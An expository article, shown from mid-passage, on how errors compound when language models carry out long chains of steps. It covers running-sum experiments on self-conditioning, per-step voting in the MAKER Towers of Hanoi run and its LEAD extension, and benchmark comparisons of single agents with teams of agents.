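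The arithmetic supports both of them. They disagree about how fast developers can reduce errors, and the answer also depends on how much reliability a user needs. At $s = 0.99$, a step accuracy of 0.999 allows only about ten steps. (METR's better-known time horizon measures tasks by human working time instead of steps.)

### A sum with the plan supplied

The formula holds only if $p$ is constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, a program supplies one or more of the words, and the model looks up their values, adds them to its last total, and replies with the new total. If the first words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the first answer is 57. If the next are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the second answer is −39. Finding the steps was the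 hard part of MathQA and GSM8K, but in this task the supplied words determine the steps, so the model has nothing to plan.

Each step processes one word, and a turn may contain several steps. Step accuracy is the share of steps that update the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Turn accuracy is the same measure for whole turns. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. Suppose the model writes −38 instead of −39, then receives "alone", worth 46, and answers 8. The second turn counts as correct because −38 + 46 = 8, but the run counts as failed from the first mistake onward.

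Sinha and colleagues first gave the models one word per turn and allowed no written reasoning. Most models made almost no mistakes at the start, and larger ones stayed accurate for longer, even when smaller ones had started equally well. Still, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50 per cent task accuracy within 15 turns. If $p$ were constant, it could be no higher than about 95.5 per cent, but the model's first steps were nearly perfect. Turn accuracy declined during the runs. Formatting errors explained little of this decline, except in Qwen3-8B, which sometimes wrote out the addition in a field meant only for the answer.

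### Errors planted in the history

A later turn comes after a longer text, which is also more likely to contain mistakes. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn had to come from length, an effect called long-context degradation. They then made a growing share of the earlier answers wrong while keeping the number of turns the same. Any further drop came from self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its earlier answers contain errors.

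Larger models handled long chains better. With a fully correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100. But they still showed self-conditioning, becoming less accurate as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning may come from the same mechanism that makes few-shot prompting work. A model continues the pattern in its context, so a history full of wrong sums acts as a set of examples of wrong sums. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) had proposed a similar explanation after finding that models predicted the last digit of an answer better when given the correct earlier digits than when they had generated those digits themselves.

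The experimenters chose where to put the errors, so hard inputs cannot explain the result. Most other evidence is weaker at ruling out that explanation. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed agent runs and judged that 20 to 48 per cent of failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. But an agent that errs twice may simply have had a difficult task, a problem that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out in observational studies generally.

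The most effective simple remedy was to hide older turns from the model, and accuracy improved as Sinha and colleagues left fewer recent turns visible. This works for a running sum because the last total is all the model needs from earlier turns. A pipeline does the same if each call receives only the current total and the next word, which may partly explain why Khot and colleagues saw fewer mistakes with separate calls than with one long answer. Asking the model to check its earlier total first helped Gemma 3 models at the start, but the longer answers soon filled their context windows. Qwen3 models made mistakes when checking. Voting among repeated answers helped only slightly.

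*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) replaces the constant error rate with one that rises with the number of steps already taken, $d$:

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L}.$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the error rate at the start, $\gamma$ sets how fast it rises, and $L$ is the number of steps over which the model can make good use of its own earlier output. For small error rates, the chance that all $d$ steps succeed is about $\exp(-\epsilon_0 d - \gamma d^2/2L)$. The squared term makes accuracy fall faster than in LeCun's formula, although the difference was modest over the 60 steps measured. The paper also found that an error at one step made an error at the next step more likely.

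### Thinking before the answer

All the models in the planted-error experiment had to answer immediately. When Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, which reinforcement learning had trained to reason before answering, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting Gemma 3 to work step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why thinking removed it in Qwen3. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct result instead of a likely continuation, which may make the model less likely to repeat earlier errors. The software also removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the history, so the model reasons afresh at each turn.

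Thinking also lets a model do far more within one turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list of words that each model could sum correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six words. The next table gives results with thinking for models from 2025. Its last column applies the horizon formula with $s = 0.8$, as if the error rate were constant.

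| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

A list of numbers can in principle be added in parallel, so a future model might do it without working through the list in order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which are believed to need more sequential work. The pattern was similar, and no model could reliably multiply even two matrices without written reasoning.

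In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested a chain in which every stage depends on the one before. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint through 64 rounds of arithmetic. Software tools did the arithmetic exactly, but the model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and copy four large numbers from call to call.

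On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those (62 per cent) were correct. If every call had the same 99 per cent accuracy, only 14 per cent of runs would be correct. A 62 per cent success rate implies an accuracy of about 99.75 per cent per call. But another 71 runs stopped without an answer, nearly half of them within the first 24 calls. Pai and Xian left these runs out of the rate because they include early stops, loops and aborted development runs. If all of them count as failures, the success rate falls to 20 per cent and the implied accuracy to 99.2 per cent per call. Seven long runs also skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, which would almost never happen if the errors were random and independent.

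Removing the model's earlier reasoning may have protected Qwen3 from its own errors, but Pai and Xian found that success collapsed when the software did this. The difference may arise because the last answer in the running sum contains the whole state, whereas in the MD5 run the model also needs its place in the round and the position of each number. Removing earlier reasoning is safe only when the next call still receives everything it needs.

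### What one step contains

Sinha and colleagues count looking up a word and adding its value as one step. To find where the errors came from, they tested the parts separately. Over long runs, models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up values or only had to add two given numbers. Accuracy slowly fell when they received each number directly and had to add it to their own running total. It was lower still on the full task, where lookup made the sum less reliable even though it caused almost no errors alone.

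Multiplying the accuracies of lookup and addition therefore doesn't give the accuracy of the combined step. Keeping the total is a third piece of work, and a test of one isolated step would miss it because drift appears only over many steps. Someone writing the plan can reasonably count "add the value of this word" as one step, but for predicting reliability it is better to count keeping the total separately. A programmer can also let ordinary code keep the total, which leaves the model with only lookup and addition, both of which it does almost perfectly.

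*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored such parts separately within the same runs. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each, it wrote how many records it had seen, copied a code in capitals and added two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Errors in recognising duplicates rose from about 0.2 per cent per step in the first half to 1.1 per cent in the second, partly because the second half contained repeats of much earlier codes.

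When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the counter failed in all 20 runs, while any effect on codes and sums was too small to detect. He also raised one counter value by 10, around record 100, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When an exact reminder of the true count came before each later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps. The counter only adds 1 each time, so it is easier than a running sum. An overall accuracy per record would have hidden the differences between the counter, codes and sums. Serval's first scoring program did hide some of them, because it gave each line only one error label, so a wrong counter could hide a wrong sum on the same line.

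The number of steps in a turn also affects accuracy. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many words they gave per turn. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns. Gemma 3 12B did best with either very short or very long turns and badly in between. The $p^n$ model predicts no difference, and the results do not suggest one best turn length for all models.

### Whether errors have to multiply

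Razied gave a reason to expect something like self-conditioning. A model learns from human-written text, which rarely contains a language model's mistakes followed by corrections. In a chess commentary, a model may write that a queen was captured when it was not, then continue as if this were true. Each further sentence takes it further from anything in its training data. Razied thought that fixing this would require a collection of model mistakes and corrections many times larger than the internet.

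A commenter in the same discussion objected that a model reasoning in writing can notice and correct its mistakes, so the probability of a wrong answer can fall as the text gets longer. Razied accepted this as a reply to the claim that factual errors can only increase, but not to the claim that long outputs drift away from the training data. The later result with thinking models weakens the second claim in practice. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts, including failed ones, and training adjusts it according to how they turn out, so nobody has to write the enormous set of corrections first.

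Miranda proposes an alternative to LeCun's model that allows for recovery. A process on the right track leaves it with probability $e$ at each step, and a process off the track returns with probability $r$. Over a long run, the process is on track for a fraction $r/(e+r)$ of the time. With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, that is 91 per cent, however long the run. Miranda presents this as a hypothesis to test on systems with a strict checker, such as software that verifies proofs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds a state of permanent failure, which can follow an action that nobody can undo, and concludes that survival over a long run depends mainly on how often the system detects errors and recovers.

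Agents recover from some errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), successful runs recovered from 71.9 per cent of their errors on average, and unsuccessful runs from 37.8 per cent. This does not prove that recovery caused the success, since easier tasks may make both more likely.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the constant error rate. Only about 5 to 10 per cent of tokens, they argue, depend on distant context, and errors cluster on these key tokens. The rest follow from grammar and the text nearby. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, they write

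$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $e_{\text{non}}$ is close to zero. If $k$ grows only with the logarithm of $n$, accuracy falls as a power of $n$, and if $k$ stops growing, accuracy stops falling.

How fast accuracy falls depends on how $k$, the number of key tokens, grows with the length of the text. Suppose 90 of 1,000 tokens are key tokens with an error rate of 1 per cent, and the others are always right. The formula then gives 40 per cent accuracy. LeCun's formula gives nearly the same result using the average error rate, 0.09 per cent. If key tokens remain a fixed share of the text, accuracy still falls exponentially. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that $k$ grows more slowly than the text but have not measured this, and describe their model as a synthesis of other findings, not a curve fitted to data. The model also offers little help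 with a running sum, because every new total matters.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, did fit curves to data. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, including arithmetic and list reversal. LeCun's formula did not fit well. In their account, small inaccuracies in the model's attention to earlier tokens add up, and the output goes wrong only when the total crosses a threshold. Because the inaccuracies are correlated, accuracy stays near 100 per cent for short tasks and then drops. The formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and a count $q$ of the directions in which errors can go. For $q = 2$ and a task of length $c$, it reduces to

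$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

The following table compares the curve for $r = 0.0001$, an illustrative value, with a constant error rate chosen to match it at length 100.

| Length | Threshold model (% correct) | Constant error rate (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100.0 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 98.2 | 79.5 |
| 100 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| 200 | 22.1 | 40.0 |
| 400 | 6.1 | 16.0 |

The threshold model predicts higher accuracy than LeCun's on short tasks and lower accuracy on tasks a few times longer. On this curve, a function would fail almost four times in five on inputs of length 200, even if a developer had seen no errors when testing it on inputs of length 20. Raju and Netrapalli also report that their formula failed completely on one task and that results deviated systematically from it on some others.

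## A million moves in the Towers of Hanoi: small steps with voting

The $p^n$ model assumes that one wrong step ruins the result. A programmer can keep most wrong steps out of a chain by running each step several times and taking a vote before the next step begins. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to have a small language model complete 1,048,575 consecutive steps without a mistake.

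Each step was a move in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The player has to move all the other disks out of the way before moving the largest, then move them back on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives $2^D - 1$ moves for $D$ disks. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

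Apple researchers had used the puzzle in 2025 to test models that reason at length before answering. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post from the company whose laboratory ran the million-step experiment, reports that models such as Claude 3.7 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 solved small puzzles perfectly but failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take only 255 moves. Those models had to write out the whole solution in one answer.

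### One move per call

Meyerson and colleagues named their system MAKER. Each call makes a single move, and its prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. If the previous move did not involve disk 1, the smallest, the strategy is to move disk 1 one peg clockwise, from the first peg to the second, the second to the third or the third to the first. Otherwise, the strategy is to make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 in place. This strategy solves the puzzle for any even number of disks.

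The model returns its move and the resulting position. A four-disk puzzle begins as follows, with each peg's disks listed from bottom to top and strokes separating the pegs.

| Step | Position in the prompt | Move returned | Position returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 3 2 1 / empty / empty | Disk 1 to the second peg | 4 3 2 / 1 / empty |
| 2 | 4 3 2 / 1 / empty | Disk 2 to the third peg | 4 3 / 1 / 2 |
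| 3 | 4 3 / 1 / 2 | Disk 1 to the third peg | 4 3 / empty / 2 1 |
| 4 | 4 3 / empty / 2 1 | Disk 3 to the second peg | 4 / 3 / 2 1 |

At every step, an ordinary program runs this loop:

1. Fill the template with the previous move and the current position, and call the model.
2. If the answer is too long or does not parse, discard it and call again.
3. Otherwise, count the answer as one vote for that exact pair of move and new position.
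4. Go back to the first instruction until one pair has at least $k$ more votes than any other.
5. Record the winning move, and put the winning position into the prompt for the next step.

With $k = 3$, three matching answers settle a step. If one of the first three differs from the other two, the step needs at least two more votes, for a result of four to one. The calls for one step do not depend on each other, so the program can make the first three at the same time.

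The prompt for each call includes only the last move from the puzzle's history. It therefore stays about the same length from the first step to the last, and it contains no earlier wrong answers to set off the self-conditioning seen in the running sums.

### How large the lead must be

Suppose each valid answer is right with probability $p$, and every wrong answer is the same wrong answer. This is the worst case for the vote, because wrong votes never split. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead. It contains some number $j$ of wrong votes and $j + k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{j+k}(1-p)^j$. Now exchange every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead, and its probability is $p^j(1-p)^{j+k}$, which is smaller by a factor of $((1-p)/p)^k$. Since this factor is the same for every such pair of sequences,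 it is also the ratio of all wrong decisions to all right ones. A decision comes sooner or later, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and

$$P(\text{step correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

For a task of $s$ independent steps, all of which must succeed,

$$P(\text{task correct}) = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

With $p = 0.999$ and no voting, the chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle is less than one in $10^{455}$. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate per step from one in a thousand to about one in a billion, which raises the chance of a perfect solution to about 0.999. With $p = 0.99$, a lead of three leaves about one error per million steps, so the chance of a perfect solution is only 0.34. A lead of four raises it to 0.99.

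Each additional vote in the required lead multiplies the error rate by $(1-p)/p$, or about a hundredth when $p = 0.99$. Raising the lead by one vote therefore allows a chain about a hundred times longer with the same chance of failure. That chance stays constant if $s\,((1-p)/p)^k$ does, so $k$ must grow in proportion to $\ln s$.

The number of votes needed to build the lead also depends on $p$. Each vote moves the lead by $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, so a step takes about $k/(2p-1)$ votes. The following values are for a 95 per cent chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle.

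| Step accuracy $p$ | Required lead $k$ | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 210 |

Even a model that gets one step in ten wrong could solve the puzzle, though it would cost about three times as much. If $p$ is below 0.5, requiring a larger lead in the vote makes a wrong decision more likely.

A better model alone is not enough to complete a chain this long. GPT-5's implied error rate in the long sums was one in 9,750 per word. At that rate, a million steps without voting would succeed less than once in $10^{46}$ attempts, whereas requiring a lead of two votes would raise the probability of success to about 0.99.

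### Several moves in one call

Under the $p^n$ model, the number of steps in a call makes no difference to reliability. It does make a difference to the cost of voting. If a call returns $m$ moves, two answers count as votes for the same thing only when they agree on all of them. The right sequence comes up with probability $p^m$. Meyerson and colleagues set the most common wrong sequence at $(1-p)p^{m-1}$, the probability of one particular slip among otherwise correct moves. The ratio between the two is still $(1-p)/p$, so the same lead gives the same protection. But only a share $p^{m-1}$ of the answers belong to either candidate, and the rest are stray sequences that the program has paid for and cannot use. With $c$ for the cost of one move in one answer, the expected cost of the task is about

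$$\frac{c\,s\,k}{p^{m-1}(2p-1)}.$$

The cost grows with $s \ln s$ for one move per call, and exponentially with the number of moves per call, $m$. At $p = 0.99$, ignoring a small change in $k$, ten moves per call cost 9 per cent more than one, a hundred cost 2.7 times as much, and a thousand cost about 23,000 times as much.

The increase is slight until $m$ approaches $1/(1-p)$, so the formula gives a strong reason to avoid very large calls but only a weak reason to use the smallest possible ones. It also omits the fixed cost of repeating the rules and the strategy in every call, which larger calls would spread over more moves. If that fixed part cost as much as the answer for one move, and $p$ stayed at 0.999, the cheapest arrangement would be about 31 moves per call, at a little over half the price of single moves. But $p$ might not stay at 0.999, since Sinha and colleagues found that models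 without written reasoning could sum only a few words in one answer.

### The run

Before paying to run the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues measured several models on random samples of its steps. The strategy fixes the right move for every position, so they knew each step's input and answer in advance and could test steps in any order. Accuracy per step hardly changed as they added disks, as a constant $p$ requires. Small models that answer without long reasoning were about as accurate as reasoning models.

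They then chose a model by the projected cost of the whole task. Among OpenAI's paid models, gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token and o3-mini the lowest error rate, but gpt-4.1-mini was projected to cost thousands of dollars less than any of the others for a 95 per cent chance of success. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but they did not use it because the service that hosted it was less dependable, a serious drawback in a job of more than three million calls.

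At the measured accuracy, the formula gave $k = 3$, which is enough for any error rate below about one in 270. Two runs of gpt-4.1-mini on the same 10,000 steps tested whether errors recurred, and no step went wrong both times. This rules out a model that makes most of its mistakes on the same steps. The test could easily miss a few steps among a million that the model repeatedly gets wrong, because at an error rate around one in a thousand each run contains only about ten errors.

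In the full run, the model got every move right. Most steps needed only the first three votes, and after that the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. A simpler rule that accepts the first answer to get three votes, whatever its lead, would also have made no mistakes. This was the only full run, and one success would not be surprising even if half of all attempts failed. The pattern of votes within the run is better evidence than the single success that the method works on this puzzle.

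Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. Disk 1 had just moved to the first peg, the second peg held only disk 13, and the third held disk 14 with disks 11 to 2 stacked on it. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the printed examples of the two wrong answers, the model read the third peg's list from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. It then wrote 13 at the start of the list in one answer and at the end in the other. Because votes had to match exactly, these counted as different answers, which made it easier for the right answer to win. When Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples after the decision, the right answer's lead kept growing.

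### Discarding suspect answers

The derivation assumes that errors are independent, but at step 10,241 they were not. MAKER guards against such steps with the second instruction in the loop, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. In the full run, the program discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or failed a strict parser. Programmers more often write parsers that repair small formatting mistakes, to avoid paying for another call. Meyerson and colleagues thought that a badly formatted answer may come from reasoning that had already gone wrong, and that another call costs little when the steps are tiny.

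Their examples make this plausible. One of the shortest answers in the first round of voting reached the right move directly, in 256 tokens. At step 539,011, the model missed that disk 1 was on top of disk 2, found three legal moves where the strategy should leave only one, and kept rechecking the same position until it reached the 2,048-token limit. Across the whole run, the error rate rose steeply for answers longer than about 700 tokens, from around one in a thousand to about one in ten.

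Few answers were that long, so removing them barely changed average accuracy and did not change the $k$ that the formula required. The benefit was fewer correlated errors. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of one in a thousand, there should be about one such step in a million ($1{,}048{,}575 \times 0.001^2 \approx 1$). They found far more when they accepted long answers and used a repairing parser. The strict parser and a lower length limit removed many of these double errors.

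A stricter check could have removed more wrong answers before the vote. The published parser requires three lists that together contain each of the twenty disks exactly once, but it does not check their order. Both wrong answers at step 10,241 put a larger disk above a smaller one, so a line of code comparing neighbouring disks would have rejected them. Such a check needs a rule that separates impossible answers from possible ones, and many tasks outside puzzles have no such rule. For those, Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the prompt between votes or using different models, so that a quirk in how one model responds to one wording doesn't affect every vote.

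### A plan supplied in advance

People supplied much of what made the experiment work. They gave the model the strategy, decided that one move was one step, and chose a task in which correct answers are always identical. The strategy amounts to a short program that a computer could run directly in moments, without error.

Meyerson and colleagues answer that nobody needs the solution, and that they chose the puzzle to measure how far a chain of model calls can go. They distinguish insight, which is discovering a plan, from execution, which is carrying it out, and claim success only for execution. Separating the two makes failures easier to interpret, because a failure in a test that combines them could come from either. They also consider the opposite complaint, that the test is too strict because real work can usually survive a few mistakes. They reply that a test with no tolerance for mistakes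 exposes rare errors that other tests would miss, and that some safety-critical systems have no tolerance either.

As an alternative to exact matching, the paper proposes another model call to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. This would extend voting to ordinary text, but the added call would have its own error rate, which the cost formula does not include. The paper takes the definition of a step as given. It considers a step good if a single call will probably get it right and no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. According to the paper, how widely the method applies depends on whether important problems can always be divided into such steps.

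A small second experiment did not supply a plan. The model, again gpt-4.1-mini, had to multiply two large numbers by splitting the problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining their answers, then splitting those problems again, up to a fixed depth of five. Other calls voted on which proposed split to use and which proposed answer to accept. Accuracy rose with the number of votes, reaching 100 per cent for pairs of five-digit numbers and 95 per cent for six-digit pairs. The model found the steps itself, but long multiplication is a textbook procedure, so this is little evidence that it could do so for problems without a standard method.

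Cognizant says large numbers of small agents might one day work together in hospitals, factories and government systems, but it describes MAKER as the execution of a known plan.

### Hard steps in a second puzzle

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested the method on another puzzle with a known plan and found that voting could fail completely. In Checkers Jumping, $n$ red checkers stand at the left of a row and $n$ blue ones at the right, with one empty cell between them. The goal is to swap the two colours. Red checkers move only right and blue ones only left, either by sliding into the empty cell or by jumping into it over one checker of the other colour. With one checker each, red slides, blue jumps over it, and red slides again. The puzzle takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves, so 17 checkers of each colour need only 323, far fewer than the 20-disk tower.

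As in MAKER, each call received the strategy and the current position and made one move. The models almost never erred on most positions, but on a few they erred more than half the time (o4-mini from $n = 12$, GPT-5.2 at $n = 15$). By contrast, in the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 per cent at any step.

A few hard steps are enough to defeat the vote. If $p = 0.4$ at one step and $k = 3$, the formula gives

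$$\frac{1}{1 + (0.6/0.4)^3} = \frac{1}{4.375} \approx 0.23.$$

The whole task can then succeed at most 23 per cent of the time, however good the model is everywhere else. Raising the lead to ten lowers this limit to 2 per cent. The average accuracy over all steps, which Meyerson and colleagues used to choose $k$, would hardly reflect this problem.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, also called LEAD, lets the model look further ahead at difficult positions. The program first asks the model for the current move $n$ times independently. If all the answers agree, it accepts the move. Otherwise, it asks for the next eight moves in one answer, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it. Both answers include a prediction of the current move, and the program collects these predictions until one move leads by three votes. An answer that starts from the earlier position counts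 only if its first move matches the move already made.

The table gives the percentage of runs that solved the puzzle, out of 50 for each entry.

| Model | $n$ | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
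| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 failed every time at $n = 15$ but succeeded 96 per cent of the time at $n = 16$, although the second puzzle is longer. These failures depend on whether the route passes through a position that the model handles badly, and have little to do with length. The bad positions differ considerably between models, so Pushkin and Abbé infer that a vote among different models might avoid the failures.

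Measurements on one hard step show how looking ahead helps. At $n = 15$, GPT-5.2 got step 63 right half the time when its answer began there. When its answer began one step earlier, it was right 74 per cent of the time at both step 62 and step 63, so an answer that was right at step 62 was almost always right at step 63. LEAD keeps only answers whose first move matches the one already accepted. If that move was right, each round of voting at step 63 adds one vote that is nearly certain to be right and one that is right half the time, so the wrong answer can hardly ever take the lead. Starting two or three steps earlier gave the right result at step 63 every time.

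This is evidence against the idea that the smallest calls are the most reliable. For o4-mini, asking for eight moves slightly lowered average accuracy but raised it on the hardest steps. On the larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it could make any number of moves per call than when it made one move per call without voting. LEAD used four to six times as many tokens as plain voting for most puzzle sizes, and 21 times as many for GPT-5.2 at $n = 17$. At $n = 14$, Qwen3-235B did worse with LEAD.

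Most of the errors in Checkers Jumping came from updating the board after a move, not from choosing the move. At one of o4-mini's two hardest steps for $n = 13$, all 50 answers contained the same correct move, but they split 33 to 17 on the resulting board. The usual mistake was to leave out one checker when copying a long row of the same colour, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Pushkin and Abbé also tested o4-mini separately on choosing moves and on carrying out given moves. Its accuracy on the full step was close to its accuracy on carrying out a given move, so errors in carrying out moves were what limited the full step.

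They therefore treated two pieces of work as one step, just as the running sums combined lookup with keeping the total. A programmer could leave the second piece, updating the board, to ordinary code, which would do it without error. Both research groups excluded such tools to test the model itself. Even without tools, a parser can immediately detect a dropped or added checker because the board is then the wrong length. The voting method in the table did not discard suspect answers, so it lacked one of MAKER's three parts. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding suspect answers would catch systematic errors in general. But a check much like the one MAKER made on its twenty disks probably would have caught the errors they describe, and in that case part of LEAD's advantage would disappear.

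### Where to take the vote

In the running-sum experiments, voting among repeated answers helped only slightly, probably because the answers came from the same long conversation, so its length and any earlier mistakes were likely to cause the same errors in all of them. MAKER gives every call a short prompt with a position that has already won a vote. This keeps $p$ high throughout, and the remaining errors come mostly from random sampling.

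It also matters when the program counts the votes. Systems that write code often produce many complete programs and choose among their outputs by majority, and Meyerson and colleagues note that most voting with language models has been on complete answers like these. This can be enough for a short chain. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a chain of 60 steps gives the right result 55 per cent of the time, and that result will get more votes than wrong results scattered over many values. In a chain of a million steps, practically no complete attempt is right, so voting on the final results doesn't help. Voting after every step stops an error before later steps depend on it.

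This makes MAKER similar to error correction in digital communication, where redundancy also removes errors before they spread. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a theory of this kind for groups of agents that check parts of each other's work, and cites MAKER as a large example. The paper calls the match only structural, because its theory deals with fixed logical checks, while MAKER relies on repeated random samples.

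*EvoMAS* (2026) describes a case in which the votes came too late. Six identical workers each evaluated a chain of about 60 nested arithmetic operations. They all defined the operations correctly in code but accumulated errors towards the end of the chain. A language model that was redesigning the system from records of its runs then replaced them with two workers that sampled at different levels of randomness, to make their errors less alike, and a third agent that only verified the results.

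## One agent or several: comparisons on the same problems

In the Towers of Hanoi, people had divided the job into single moves before the first call, but most jobs are not divided in advance. An agent is a model that chooses its own next action in a loop, usually with tools. A programmer can give an undivided job to one agent or split it among several agents or calls. To find out which works better, researchers have to try both on the same problems, with the same tools and about the same amount of computation.

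Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with groups of agents across 260 configurations, each combining one model, one benchmark and one arrangement of agents. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5. The figures here come from a 2026 revision of the paper, which differs from the first version.

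### Five arrangements

A single agent does everything in one loop and sees its own history. The four kinds of team have three working agents each. In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. A decentralised team debates for three rounds to reach a consensus. In a centralised team, an extra agent called the orchestrator divides the job, checks the workers' results and combines them, over at most five rounds. A hybrid team is a centralised team whose workers can also send each other some messages directly.

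All five arrangements had the same task prompts and tools. Kim and colleagues also matched computation by giving each team member fewer rounds than a single agent got. They report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every arrangement.

Other figures in the paper are inconsistent with an equal budget. The settings allow a single agent ten iterations but a centralised team up to 45 (three workers, five rounds, three iterations each). Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents on average (46.3 against 46.6 per cent), so with equal tokens their successes per token should also have been about equal. Kim and colleagues report less than a third as many for the teams. The teams therefore probably used more computation. If so, the results where they did worse than single agents are stronger evidence against them, and some of their gains may come from the extra computation.

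### Gains and losses by benchmark

The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent appears as +81 per cent.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent (%) | Best team (%) | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9 | 63.1, centralised (+81%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across many web pages | 31.8 | 34.7, decentralised (+9%) | Independent (−35%) |
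| Workbench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9 | 66.4, decentralised (+6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Work at a computer's command line | 34.4 | 35.0, independent (+2%) | Centralised (−19%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 52.2 | 51.1, hybrid (−2%) | Independent (−15%) |
| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6, hybrid (−39%) | Independent (−70%) |

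The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3 per cent, which does little to predict the change on any particular job. Each model attempted only 20 problems on each of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so a single model's score on either benchmark is uncertain by about plus or minus 20 points.

Kim and colleagues read the records of runs to see why PlanCraft and Finance Agent had such different results. A single agent making a diorite wall in PlanCraft looks up the recipe, moves six pieces of diorite into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, a second checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. The first two jobs used turns and messages but were hardly subtasks, because the lookup is immediate and every agent can already see the inventory.

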